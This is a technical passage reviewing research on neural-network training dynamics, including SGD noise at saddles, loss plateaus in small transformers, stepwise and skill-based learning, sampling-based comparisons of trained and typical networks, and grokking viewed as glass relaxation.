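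In a problem with one weight and two minima separated by a barrier, runs escaped from a sharp quadratic minimum if the learning rate was high enough, but none escaped from a degenerate minimum. The learning rate and the sharpness of the minimum affected the escape rate much more than the batch size did.

These stuck runs do not increase training error, since the valley already has the lowest loss. The formula has a worse consequence for saddles, which are all free of noise in these models. If h is not zero, the average gradient can vanish only where ∇h = 0, and the gradient of every example vanishes there too. The models are very small and linear in their inputs, and it is still unclear when noise follows curvature in realistic networks.

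### Batch size and learning rate

If noise helps training escape, a larger learning rate or a smaller batch should shorten a plateau. This reasoning comes mainly from work on local minima. Furman and colleagues note that larger batches and smaller steps make a barrier harder to cross, although they consider noise an inefficient way to leave a bad basin. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size lets runs move between valleys for longer before settling, and favours flatter valleys.

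At a saddle whose noise vanishes, the effect is the opposite. Averaging B examples divides the variance σ² of x by B. When the noise is much stronger than the signal, the one-weight saddle attracts SGD if

η/B > 2m/σ²

so both a larger learning rate and a smaller batch strengthen the attraction.

Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, measured both effects in a four-layer transformer with about 600,000 weights, trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The model has to choose among 20 answers using a short selector in the input, and its loss stalls while it ignores the selector. On this plateau the curvature ranges from about −0.005 to about 2.8, so the model is near a saddle whose escape direction curves about 560 times less than its most sharply curved one.

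Raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002 lengthened the plateau from 2,100 to 7,550 steps. At a strict saddle without noise, a higher learning rate should have shortened it. Runs with smaller batches took many more steps, mostly because each step used less data, but runs with the smallest batch also used the most examples in total.

| Batch size | Steps to leave the plateau | Examples processed |
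|---|---|---|
| 32 | 23,200 | 742,000 |
| 64 | 7,200 | 461,000 |
| 128 | 3,200 | 410,000 |
| 256 | 1,600 | 410,000 |
| 512 | 1,000 | 512,000 |

Sahasrabudhe argues that noise acts mostly in the steep directions and makes it harder for the weights to line up with the shallow one. During the plateau, successive changes in the weights had almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.04, which jumped to about 0.8 at the escape. Sahasrabudhe did not measure the direction of the noise itself. Most settings had only one run, and in those with three, the standard deviation of the plateau length was 22% to 71% of its mean, so the 1.8-fold difference in examples could be chance. The learning-rate effect is larger and ran in one direction, but a larger learning rate also makes the steps longer, which can cause overshooting in the steep directions.

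### Adaptive optimisers

Adam and other adaptive methods rescale the gradient noise along with the step. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) cites a proof that this can speed up escape by making the noise near a critical point equally strong in all directions, close to the condition of Ge and colleagues. It also cites cases in which SGD converged to degenerate saddles in practice.

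Rescaling doesn't always help when the noise vanishes. In the one-weight model, with x equal to 1 or −1.1, Ziyin and colleagues ran AMSGrad, a variant of Adam that divides by the largest gradient average so far. It converged to the maximum with and without momentum. Adam without momentum also converged to the maximum, while Adam with momentum escaped it but didn't settle at a minimum.

Adaptive steps can also help when the gradient has no noise. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) compares optimisers that fit a network to an image using the full dataset at every step. L-BFGS, which estimates curvature from past gradients, never left its first saddle. Adam made good progress before stalling near a saddle, and reached a reconstruction quality of 78.2 decibels. SOAP, which rescales the gradient along estimated curvature directions, peaked at 77.65 decibels and ended more than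 5 decibels lower.

### Collapse to simpler networks

In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) studied this attraction in full-size image classifiers. Their theory concerns sets of weights that SGD cannot leave once it is exactly inside them, such as the set where two units are identical or where one unit's weights are all zero. In one dimension, noise attracts the weights to such a set under the same signal-to-noise condition as in the one-weight example.

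Strong gradient noise can drive training to a maximum of the loss. For example, the loss ¼(θ² − μ)² has a maximum at zero and minima at ±√μ. With noise of strength ζθ, every run ends at the maximum when ζ is above √(2μ), which is 1.73 for μ = 1.5. In simulations, runs at ζ = 0.1 stayed near the two minima, and runs at ζ = 2.5 collapsed to zero.

Chen and colleagues trained two classifiers. They trained VGG-16, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. They trained ResNet-18, which adds shortcut connections between layers, for a million steps at 0.02 on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes. In both networks they replaced the ReLUs with GELUs, because ReLU networks have further symmetries that would complicate the count. Several layers ended up with large groups of units whose input and output weights were nearly identical.

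To see what controls the collapse, they removed units with very small weights and counted two units as identical if they differed by less than 10% of their norms. After 100,000 steps, higher learning rates generally left fewer independent units. In VGG-16, the share of independent units dropped sharply where the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512, which means much of the added width went unused. More label noise also reduced the number of independent units.

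In theory, reducing the batch size should have the same effect as raising the learning rate, but the number of independent units changed with batch size in more complicated ways. Chen and colleagues suspect that drawing examples without replacement and randomly altering the images contributed to this. Every run also used weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero at each step, so the experiments don't separate its effect from that of the noise.

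### When collapse helps

A network held near a saddle fits its training data less well than it could, but may do better on new data. Chen and colleagues trained both classifiers at a learning rate of 0.1 and dropped it to 0.01 after 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps. Training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps, but runs with a later drop reached higher test accuracy and had fewer independent units at the time of the drop.

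They explain this with a two-layer linear network trained on noisy labels. While a mode's learned strength is tiny, its logarithm drifts at the rate

2s − ηζ²

where s is the mode's strength in the training data and ζ the size of the gradient noise. Modes with s below ηζ²/2 shrink towards zero. Suppose s = 0.05 and ηζ² = 0.2, so the rate is −0.1. After a tenfold drop in the learning rate, it becomes +0.08. If the first phase lasted time T, the mode needs 1.25T just to recover what it lost, which takes 12.5 times as many steps because each step is now ten times smaller. A long first phase can therefore keep weak modes out of the network until training ends.

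Not learning the weak modes helps if they mostly reflect errors in the labels. In simulations with a rank-8 teacher and noisy labels, students with stronger gradient noise had lower test error. If the labels are exact, a weak mode is a real part of the target, and a network that never learns it does worse on new data too.

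## The loss plateau in small transformers

Sahasrabudhe trained a transformer that stalled while it ignored the selector, a short part of its input. Many small transformers stall similarly when each answer depends on only a few positions in a sequence.

A transformer turns each token in a sequence, such as a word or digit, into a vector, its hidden representation, and passes these vectors through a series of layers. In an attention layer, each position collects information from other positions, and the attention map lists how much weight it gives to each. The model calculates these weights from the vectors, using trained key and query matrices. A small fully connected network, the MLP, then processes each position separately. Finally, an output layer assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability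 given to the correct token.

### Adding neighbouring numbers

Gopalani and Hu (2025) studied these delays in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, mostly with transformers of one or two layers. In their main task, the input is 16 random integers from 1 to 16. The first output copies the first input, and every later output is the sum of the input at the same position and the one before it, modulo 17. If the input begins 5, 14, 3, the output begins 5, 2, 0.

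A model with one attention layer can solve this task perfectly, so larger models are overparameterised in the sense that they have more capacity than the task needs. Training used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0001 and 256 new sequences at every step. Because no batch is repeated, the delay differs from grokking, in which a network generalises long after fitting its training data.

The loss hardly changed between about steps 50 and 150, then dropped suddenly as accuracy jumped. During the plateau, the model already copied the first number correctly but got most of the others wrong. When the model can only guess an output, the loss on it is about ln 17 ≈ 2.83, because the 17 possible values are almost equally likely.

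Other tasks also had partial solutions. In multi-digit addition, the model first learned the leading digit, which is 0 or 1. When the task was to rearrange a sequence in a given order, it first produced the right tokens in the wrong order.

The plateau also appeared in models with up to six layers or several attention heads, and with SGD instead of Adam. Narrower models, with 64- or 128-component vectors, took longer to converge. The main model used linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the function that normally turns attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Earlier work had attributed sudden learning to the softmax, but the plateau still occurred without it, though it was shorter.

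### What changes while the loss is flat

During the first 50 steps, the model began to repeat its outputs, and the share of neighbouring outputs that were equal rose to about 0.8. In correct answers that share is about 0.06, since two neighbouring sums are equal only if the inputs on either side of their shared input match.

The hidden representations at different output positions also became almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means the same direction). This average excludes the first position, which the model had already learned. The vectors entering the attention layer were not nearly parallel, so the similarity arose in that layer. Nearly parallel vectors lead to nearly the same prediction, which fits the repeated tokens.

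Repetition in the training data can't fully explain this. In a task where each output is the sum of all inputs so far, neighbouring outputs are never equal, yet the model still used only a few distinct tokens early on, and the similarity reached 0.8. When the task was to repeat the first input 16 times, the loss had no visible plateau. Repetitive outputs therefore seem easy to learn, although Gopalani and Hu leave open why training favours them so strongly.

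In the attention map, the share of total attention that went to the inputs each output depends on rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8. Much of the early rise happened while the loss was flat. Repetition and similarity were already falling by then.

Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found similar hidden progress in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*. They trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition and graph search, and checked whether a linear classifier could read the intermediate steps of a standard algorithm from the hidden representations. In binary addition, the carry bits at early positions became readable before the loss dropped.

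Removing the carry information from a model that had solved 16-bit addition raised its loss from below 10⁻⁹ to 0.03, while removing a random direction hardly changed it. Removing the feature for the next input bit had no effect for 16-bit numbers but did a lot of damage for 32-bit numbers. Many early features faded after the loss dropped, so the final solution may not use them.

### Changing the attention map during training

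Gopalani and Hu then tested whether slow learning of the attention map causes the plateau. In one set of runs, they multiplied the attention on the relevant positions by a constant. In another, they fixed some parts of the model at their values from a finished run and trained the rest from scratch.

| Intervention | Plateau | Peak similarity of representations |
|---|---|---|
| None | About steps 50 to 150 | About 0.95 |
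| Relevant attention × 10 from the start | Shorter | About 0.6 |
| Relevant attention × 0.5 or × 0.2 from the start | Much longer | High for longer |
| Finished embeddings, key and query matrices | No significant plateau | About 0.45 |
| Finished embeddings and all attention matrices | No significant plateau, slightly faster | About 0.15 |
| Finished MLP and output layer | Still present | Still high |
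| Finished embeddings and output layer | Still present | Still high |

Multiplying the attention by 10 also worked when it began at step 25, 50 or 75. This is weaker evidence than the runs with finished parts, because the multiplication also makes the gradients through those positions larger. Finished embeddings alone didn't help, but adding the finished key and query matrices removed the plateau, so the attention map must be the main bottleneck in this task. These runs don't explain why the map is slow to learn, which Gopalani and Hu also leave open.

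### A solvable attention layer

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for a simpler case in *The emergence of sparse attention*. The input is a sequence of T random d-dimensional vectors, and the target is a fixed matrix W* times the last vector. The model averages the vectors using softmax weights that depend only on position, then multiplies the result by a trainable matrix W.

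Gradient flow then reduces to two numbers that both start at zero. One is w, the size of W along W*, and the other is a, the lead of the last vector's attention score over the rest. While the last vector still receives little attention, they approximately obey

dw/dt = eᵃ/(√d·T)

da/dt = w·eᵃ/(√d·T)

At the start, each vector gets a share 1/T of the attention, so W receives only a weak signal about the last vector. The attention scores receive no gradient until W has grown, because when W = 0 the output is the same whichever vector the layer selects. After that, W and the attention scores speed up each other's learning, and the loss drops suddenly. Two layers of a linear network interact in a similar way.

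Zucchet and colleagues linearise the equations around the start, which gives

t = (√d·T/2) ln(ε·√d·T)

as the time for the loss to fall by a fraction ε. The linear version replaces eᵃ with 1 + a and so underestimates the acceleration. With the exponential kept, the two equations imply w² = 2a, and integrating gives a plateau of about 1.25·√d·T with no logarithm. This fits their simulations better, in which the length grew as T^0.99 and d^0.49. For T = 512 and d = 64, the logarithm would raise these exponents to about 1.12 and 0.56.

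Despite the resemblance to linear networks, a saddle doesn't cause this plateau. The starting gradient is small but nonzero, and the full equations have no critical point at any finite w and a. Gopalani and Hu didn't measure curvature, so it is unclear whether their models were near a saddle. Rawal and DeWeese's escape law doesn't resolve this, because it covers only fully connected networks.

The equations also predict the effects of the interventions. With T = 512 and d = 64, the plateau lasts about 5,100 units of time. If the attention were already correct, learning W would take time of order d, or 64. If W were already correct, learning the attention would take about T, or 512. The first prediction agrees with Gopalani and Hu's runs. The second implies a tenfold speedup, but a finished MLP helped little in their runs. Their task is harder, since the model must add two numbers rather than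 just copy one through a matrix.

Zucchet and colleagues also trained full transformers with Adam. The loss again dropped suddenly, and power laws described the plateau length well, but with different exponents. The table shows how much longer the plateau gets when the problem doubles in size. In the recall task, the model sees a list of key–value pairs and has to return the value for a given key.

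| Model and task | Sequence twice as long | Twice the input dimension or vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable attention layer | 2.0 times | 1.4 times |
| Two-layer transformer, similar regression task | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| Transformer, recall task | 4.8 times | 1.7 times |

No theory yet predicts the exponents for the full transformers. The exponents change with the optimiser, the architecture and details of the task. SGD made the plateaus much longer than Adam did. Zucchet and colleagues suspect that sequence length matters so much for recall because two attention layers have to learn their patterns together.

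They also found that repetition in the data shortens the delay. If the relevant vector appears B times in each sequence, the layer gives it B times as much attention at the start, and the plateau in the solvable model shrinks by a factor of B. If instead one particular vector fills the relevant position in a share p of the examples, the plateau's length falls by a factor of √(p²d + (1−p)²), which is about 4 for d = 64 and p = 0.5.

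In the recall task, repetition within a sequence made learning up to four times as fast, and repetition across examples made it up to twice as fast. But with too much repetition, the model learned shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent value, which fail on data without repetition.

### Staircases in image models

Image models also have stepwise loss curves, at least when their outputs start small. Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, trained networks without labels to give two crops of the same image similar vectors, while keeping the vectors of different images varied. For a linear model with small weights, they solved the dynamics. Each direction in the output appears at a time of about

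t = −ln(s²γ)/(8γ)

where γ is the strength of that direction in the data and s its initial size. The time depends on s only through a logarithm, as at a strict saddle.

They then trained ResNet-50, a residual network with 50 layers. With small initial weights, the loss fell in clear steps, and each step added one dimension to the output vectors. With ordinary initial weights and learning rates, the dimensions still emerged in sequence, though sometimes a few at a time. The linear theory didn't predict well when the steps would occur in the residual networks.

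In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) made the network's outputs small in a different way, by dividing them by a constant γ (unrelated to the γ above). They trained several kinds of image classifier on a fresh batch at every step. When γ was large, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped, sometimes in several steps. These stepwise drops appeared in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. During the plateau, the hidden representations were already aligning with the correct classes, another case of hidden progress.

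At a fixed learning rate, the time before the loss first drops grows in proportion to γ. A larger γ also allows a larger learning rate, up to a limit proportional to γ^(2/L) for a feed-forward network with L layers. The minimum number of steps needed to end the plateau therefore grows as γ^(1−2/L). For L = 4, making γ 100 times larger raises this minimum tenfold.

This is the power law for small initial weights, written in terms of γ. In a chain of L linear layers, dividing the output by γ is equivalent to starting every layer at scale ε = γ^(−1/L), so ε^(−(L−2)) equals γ^(1−2/L). If γ is too large for the training budget, the network does not learn before training ends. With enough training, networks with large γ usually matched or beat those with γ = 1.

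### Language models and many skills at once

Gopalani and Hu also looked in language models for the symptoms they had seen on plateaus. In four Pythia models, the similarity between hidden representations rose from 0.4–0.65 to above 0.9 within a few training steps. In the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. Some early outputs repeated one token. These measurements show the same symptoms at a larger scale, but they don't include the loss or the attention map, so they are not evidence of a plateau.

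The loss curves of large language models are usually smooth after the early phase. One explanation is that a model learns many separate skills, each suddenly, and the drops average out. Suppose the k-th most common skill contributes to the loss in proportion to k^(−α), with α above 1. After the model has learned the first n skills, the remaining loss is proportional to n^(−(α−1)). *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) derives how the remaining loss falls with the number of training steps S. If learning a skill takes time inversely proportional to its frequency, the loss falls as S^(−(α−1)/α). If all skills take equally long and the model learns them one after another, it falls as S^(−(α−1)). With α = 1.5, a hundred times more steps cut the loss by a factor of about 4.6 in the first case and 10 in the second. Neither curve has plateaus when there are many skills.

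Small experiments support this. *Position* (2025) describes a two-layer network that learned many parity problems whose frequencies followed a power law, and its total loss also followed a power law. In a similar experiment in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), the power law held only between an initial plateau and a late one. When a model learns only a few skills, the drops in loss don't average out into a smooth curve. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) reports a transformer whose loss fell in separate sharp drops, including one when it learned to copy facts from earlier in the sequence. Some later skills emerged together without a sharp drop.

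Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for sudden learning that smooth loss curves hide. They split the change in each token's loss into contributions from movement along different directions in weight space, then grouped tokens whose contributions changed in similar ways. They trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers, and its total loss was nearly flat after about 1,000 steps. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves didn't isolate those that require a carry, which made up at most 51% of any group. With their method, one group was 97% carry tokens, and about 36% of the groups had their breakthrough after step 1,000.

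A breakthrough here is the point where a curve accelerates most. Every curve has such a point, so the 36% describes when groups improved, but not how abruptly. In a model with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups that correspond to grammatical constructions. The loss for some of these groups dropped suddenly even though the total loss was smooth. Kangaslahti and colleagues tested only small models, because the method needs frequent checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute.

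The evidence from larger models is more about the order in which they learn skills than how suddenly they learn them. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), Liu, Sun and colleagues tracked 91 simple tasks in models with 410 million to 13 billion weights. The models reached a fixed accuracy on these tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last. But the checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart, too far apart to tell a sudden jump from a gradual rise within that interval.

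Language models can also have visible plateaus for other reasons. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that early in training, at every model size it tested, the loss typically falls quickly and then changes abruptly to a slower power law, but keeps falling. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) reports a real plateau around the end of warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises to its full value. It attributes this plateau to a learning rate that is too large for the sharp curvature early in training. A lower learning rate should help with this kind of plateau but would lengthen one caused by a weak gradient.

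## Trained networks compared with sampled ones

Real data, such as images or house prices, has no teacher network that gives the best solution, and a network that fits its training data perfectly may still do badly on new data. Many weight settings fit the same training data equally well, so researchers can pick one at random and check whether a trained network generalises better or worse than that one.

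Physicists call the result of such a random pick the equilibrium state. A plainer name is "typical network". Other networks with the same training loss may have higher test accuracy. Suppose nearly all the weight settings at some training loss have a test accuracy near 80%, and a tiny share reach 95%. A trained network that scores 85% then beats the typical one but falls well short of the best one at that loss.

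### Wang–Landau sampling

Random weights almost never fit the data. For example, a classifier that guesses among ten classes labels all 30 images in a set correctly with probability 10⁻³⁰. Wang–Landau sampling (2001) finds networks that fit by gradually adjusting a random walk until it visits rare networks as often as common ones.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, apply the method to networks in which each weight is +1 or −1, which makes it easy to follow. They sort the networks into cells by training accuracy A and test accuracy Q, and estimate g(A, Q), the number of networks in each cell.

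1. Set g to 1 in every cell, set a factor f to e ≈ 2.718, and start a count of visits to each cell at zero.
2. Flip a few weights at random and calculate the accuracies A′ and Q′ of the new network.
3. Move to the new network with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise keep the old network.
4. Multiply g in the current cell by f and add one to the cell's count.
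5. When even the least visited cell has more than about 80% of the average count, replace f by its square root, clear the counts and continue. Stop when f is almost exactly 1.

The walk at first visits a cell with many networks more often, so that cell's g grows quickly and the walk becomes less likely to enter it. The visits even out once g is proportional to the true number of networks in each cell. Suppose one cell holds 1,000 networks and another holds one, and each proposal picks any of the 1,001 at random. From the large cell, the walk moves to the small one in 1 of 1,001 steps. From the small cell, nearly every proposal leads to the large one, but the walk accepts only 1 in 1,000 of them. The two rates are equal, so the walk spends half its time at the one network in the small cell.

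Early on, the rising estimates push the walk away from regions it has already visited. *Density of states in neural networks* (2024) points out that this makes it explore far more than drawing networks at random would.

With continuous weights, the volume of weight space in a cell replaces the number of networks, and the logarithm of that volume is called the entropy. A cell whose entropy is higher by 10 has about 22,000 times the volume. The total volume is finite only if the weights have limits, so the entropy can depend on the limits the researcher chooses.

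Changing one weight at a time is also too slow for larger networks. Wang–Landau molecular dynamics instead treats each weight as the position of a particle and moves them all at once. Forces push the particles towards cells with low estimated entropy, while friction and random kicks keep their speed steady. The forces depend on how test accuracy responds to the weights, so the sampler needs the test labels and is used to measure entropy, not to train networks.

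### Forty points on a spiral

The first comparison of this kind, in Zhang's (2022) *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, used ReLU networks trained to tell apart two intertwined spirals in the plane, with only 20 training points on each. The networks had three or four hidden layers of six or eight units. Zhang trained 100 of them with Adam in each of eight conditions, for 2,000 or 5,000 epochs, and compared their average test accuracy with the typical accuracy at the same training loss.

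The trained networks averaged 71% to 78%, depending on the condition, and the typical ones 83% to 87%. Longer training narrowed the gap from 11 or 12 points to 9 to 11. The study showed that Adam can reliably end at networks that generalise worse than randomly chosen ones with the same loss, but it is now mainly of historical interest because it covers only one artificial problem with two inputs.

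### The high-entropy advantage

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, repeated the comparison on a wider range of problems. They call it a high-entropy advantage when the typical network generalises better than the trained one at equal training loss. For each task, they averaged the results of between 40 and 200 networks trained with SGD.

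| Task | Trainable weights | Training examples | Typical network compared with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two spirals (smallest network) | 116 | 40 | Much higher test accuracy |
| House prices | 6,661 | 730 | Clearly lower test loss |
| MNIST digits | 362 | 250 | Higher test accuracy, mainly at low training loss |
| Electronic band gap of polymers | 38,501 | about 449 | Slightly lower or equal test loss |

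They also found a strong advantage in a 10-layer residual network with 43,604 weights, trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. They count the polymer task as language modelling because a pretrained language model first turns each chemical formula into a vector. But that model stayed frozen, and they sampled only the small fully connected network that predicts a number from the vector.

Yang and colleagues attribute the advantage to simplicity. A network that fits the data with a simple rule needs only some of its units. The rest can vary freely, so the rule occupies a larger volume of parameter space than one that uses every unit to memorise examples. If simple rules also generalise better, so will the typical network that fits the data.

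The advantage depends on width. On a regression version of the spiral problem, they sampled networks with two hidden layers of 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 units each, and trained the comparison networks with Adam because SGD did much worse. The advantage shrank as the networks got wider and disappeared at 1,000 units, where the network had more than a million weights. It was also larger in narrow networks on the house-price, MNIST and polymer tasks. The 2026 journal version reports the same dependence on width.

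### Guess and Check

Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis in 2023. It holds that, among weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy much more volume than those that don't. SGD would then find good networks mainly because they are so common, and its own biases would matter little. Chiang and colleagues supported this with a procedure called Guess and Check, which draws random weights until a network makes no training errors. The resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained with SGD.

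Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced that result partly to poor initial weights for SGD. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which made the weights very large for a network of this kind. Large weights make the outputs large, so the loss and its gradient become tiny as soon as the network classifies every training example correctly. SGD then effectively stops while some examples are still close to the boundary between the classes.

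Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 small convolutional networks to tell zeros from sevens, using 16 MNIST images. With the large starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and Guess and Check 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, SGD rose to 96.3%, while Guess and Check stayed about the same because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network doesn't change its classifications. When they ran SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found, it improved almost all of them, even though they already fitted the training data perfectly.

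They also tested the effects of network size. Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, but not when randomly sampled. Since width also did not change the chance that a random network fits the data, they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Extra depth made random networks generalise worse, and SGD-trained networks either got worse too or stayed the same.

Even the networks trained with SGD generalised less well than their architecture allowed. When Peleg and Hein trained their narrowest network on 400 images, it generalised much better than it had with a few images. Weights that generalise well therefore existed, but SGD didn't find them from the smaller dataset. Another algorithm might not have found them either, since a few images may not contain enough information to identify them.

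### More images, a smaller gap

The computation Guess and Check needs grows rapidly with the size of the training set, so Peleg and Hein were limited to two classes and at most 32 images. Pakman and colleagues used Wang–Landau sampling to handle ten classes and 30, 300 or 600 training images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. Their three convolutional networks had about 76,000 to 152,000 binary weights. They also trained the same networks with BinaryConnect, a method that adjusts a real-valued copy of the weights and uses only its signs to calculate the output.

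The table shows test accuracies for the smallest network. "Typical" is the most common test accuracy among networks that make no training errors, and "trained" is the average test accuracy after full-batch training with Adam.

| Training images | MNIST, typical | MNIST, trained | Fashion-MNIST, typical | Fashion-MNIST, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
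| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Trained networks outperformed sampled ones by at least 5 points in all 18 combinations of dataset, network and training-set size. Their lead generally shrank as the training set grew. For the smallest network on MNIST, it fell from 30 points with 30 images to 13.5 points with 600. For the deeper network on MNIST, however, it fell from 25.7 to 8.3 points and then rose to 12.6.

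Each sampling run with 300 or 600 images took between 274 and 645 hours on four or six GPUs. Pakman and colleagues sampled only networks with at most five training errors, and these covered a limited range of test accuracies. The method is far from usable on networks of practical size.

### Why more data should help typical networks

A badly generalising network is less likely to fit every training example by luck when there are more of them. A network that errs on 10% of new examples has about a 4% chance of getting 30 random examples right, but only about a 3 × 10⁻²⁸ chance of getting 600 right. Networks that make almost no errors usually still fit, so they come to make up most of the remaining volume. Consistent with this, Pakman and colleagues found that test accuracies among fitting networks varied less as the training set grew.

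Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, turn this idea into a theorem for ReLU networks with continuous weights. They consider a network of width W and depth D, drawn uniformly at random from all those that fit n exact labels to within a small tolerance, with every weight between fixed limits. They assume that a smaller network, of width w and depth d, can reproduce the true function. The chance that the large network is off by more than the tolerance on a new input is then, up to constants and logarithms, at most

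w·d·W·D / n

The proof places the small network inside the large one in many different ways. The weights outside the small network can vary widely as long as they barely change the output, so the good solutions together have an exponentially large volume. The volume of the remaining networks shrinks with each additional training example.

With w = 4, d = 2, W = 100 and D = 5, the numerator is 4,000, although the large network has more than 40,000 weights. The data requirement therefore grows more slowly than the number of weights. But the bound is uninformative until n is well above 4,000, and most of the sampling experiments used a few hundred examples or fewer. It also doesn't compare the random network with a trained one, and Madhow and Wang note that running such a sampler isn't feasible.

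### Does data size explain the conflict?

Pakman and colleagues suggest that the earlier results disagree because the studies used different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 images and found a large advantage for SGD, while Yang and colleagues used more data and found the opposite. But the number of examples can't be the whole explanation, because Yang and colleagues used only 250 images in their MNIST task, and gradient training still beat sampling by 17 points in the binary networks with 300 images.

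The number of examples per weight fits the results better. The table calculates it from the published sizes.

| Experiment | Examples per weight | Better at generalising |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, MNIST | 0.69 | Typical |
| Yang and colleagues, two spirals | 0.34 | Typical |
| Yang and colleagues, house prices | 0.11 | Typical |
| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | Typical |
| Yang and colleagues, polymers | 0.01 | Typical, slightly, or equal |
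| Pakman and colleagues, MNIST, 600 images | 0.008 | Trained, by 13.5 points |
| Pakman and colleagues, MNIST, 30 images | 0.0004 | Trained, by 30 points |
| Yang and colleagues, spiral regression, width 1,000 | below 0.0003 | Equal |

This pattern would also explain why the high-entropy advantage shrinks with width, since a wider network has fewer examples per weight. The pattern is rough, because the experiments also differ in task, optimiser and type of weight. None of the three studies deliberately varied the number of examples per weight while holding everything else fixed.

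The studies also match the networks differently. Yang and colleagues compare them at equal training loss, whereas Peleg and Hein, like Pakman and colleagues, require only that both make no training errors. A random network may meet this requirement with many examples still close to the decision boundary. Training keeps lowering the loss after the last error disappears, which moves the examples further from the boundary. Peleg and Hein measured larger margins in networks trained with SGD. Part of the advantage of gradient training in these two studies may therefore come from training further, and a random network with an equally low loss might do better than the ones sampled.

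Matching networks by loss is also imperfect. Peleg and Hein point out that scaling up the weights of a ReLU network that classifies everything correctly lowers its loss without changing its predictions.

### Grokking as the relaxation of a glass

Sometimes a network generalises badly for a long time during training and then starts to generalise well. Power and colleagues described this in 2022 and called it grokking. They trained transformers on arithmetic with remainders, such as adding two numbers modulo a prime. Training accuracy quickly reached nearly 100%, but test accuracy stayed very low until much later, when it jumped to nearly 100%.

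*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) compares the delay to the behaviour of glass. When a liquid cools too quickly for its molecules to form a crystal, they get stuck in a disordered state, which then relaxes very slowly towards a more stable one. The training loss corresponds to the energy. Fast training lowers the loss before the weights can settle into a typical arrangement, and the late rise in test accuracy corresponds to this slow relaxation.

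They tested this on a one-layer transformer with about 215,000 weights. The main task was x + y modulo 67, with half of the 4,489 possible pairs as training data. They used Wang–Landau molecular dynamics to map the entropy at each combination of training loss and test accuracy, then drew the path of AdamW training on the map. The loss fell first while test accuracy stayed near zero, and then accuracy rose at low loss. Typical networks at the same low loss generalised well, so the gap between them and the trained network was very large before its accuracy rose.

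The gap was even clearer for x² + y, which the transformer took longer to learn. For x³ + xy² + y, neither the trained transformer nor the typical networks generalised, although some typical networks reached about 20% test accuracy, compared with 1.5% for guessing.

The transformer has only about 0.01 training examples per weight. Based on the table above, we would expect a small gap at that ratio, so the ratio can't explain the size of the gap.

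On the entropy map, the volume doesn't dip between the memorising networks and the generalising ones, and the typical test accuracy changes smoothly with the loss. This lack of a barrier is Zhang and colleagues' main evidence against the theory of Rubin and colleagues, who had argued that grokking is a first-order phase transition, like the freezing of water, in which a system must pass through unfavourable states to get from one stable state to another. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the delay occurs because the optimiser moves slowly. At low training loss the gradients are very small, so it takes a long time to reach the typical region.

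The map may not show a barrier between two networks, because it summarises 215,000 weights in two numbers, and networks that are close together on it may be far apart in weight space. Rubin and colleagues also studied a different kind of network, a two-layer teacher–student model, so both results could be correct.

Zhang and colleagues then removed grokking with a known method, keeping the norm of all the weights fixed, here at 30. The training path ran close to the typical curve, as the comparison with glass predicts for slow cooling, but typical networks kept a small advantage. The team hasn't yet tested whether the delay obeys the quantitative laws that physicists have found for real glasses.

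In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) offer a different explanation based on weight decay. They prove that gradient flow with a small weight decay λ has two phases. The weights first move as if there were no decay, until they reach a connected set of critical points. After a time of order 1/λ, they start to drift slowly along that set towards weights with a smaller norm. Halving λ should therefore roughly double the delay. The theorem covers small decay and gradient flow, so it doesn't apply directly to the runs on the entropy map, which used AdamW with a weight decay of 1.

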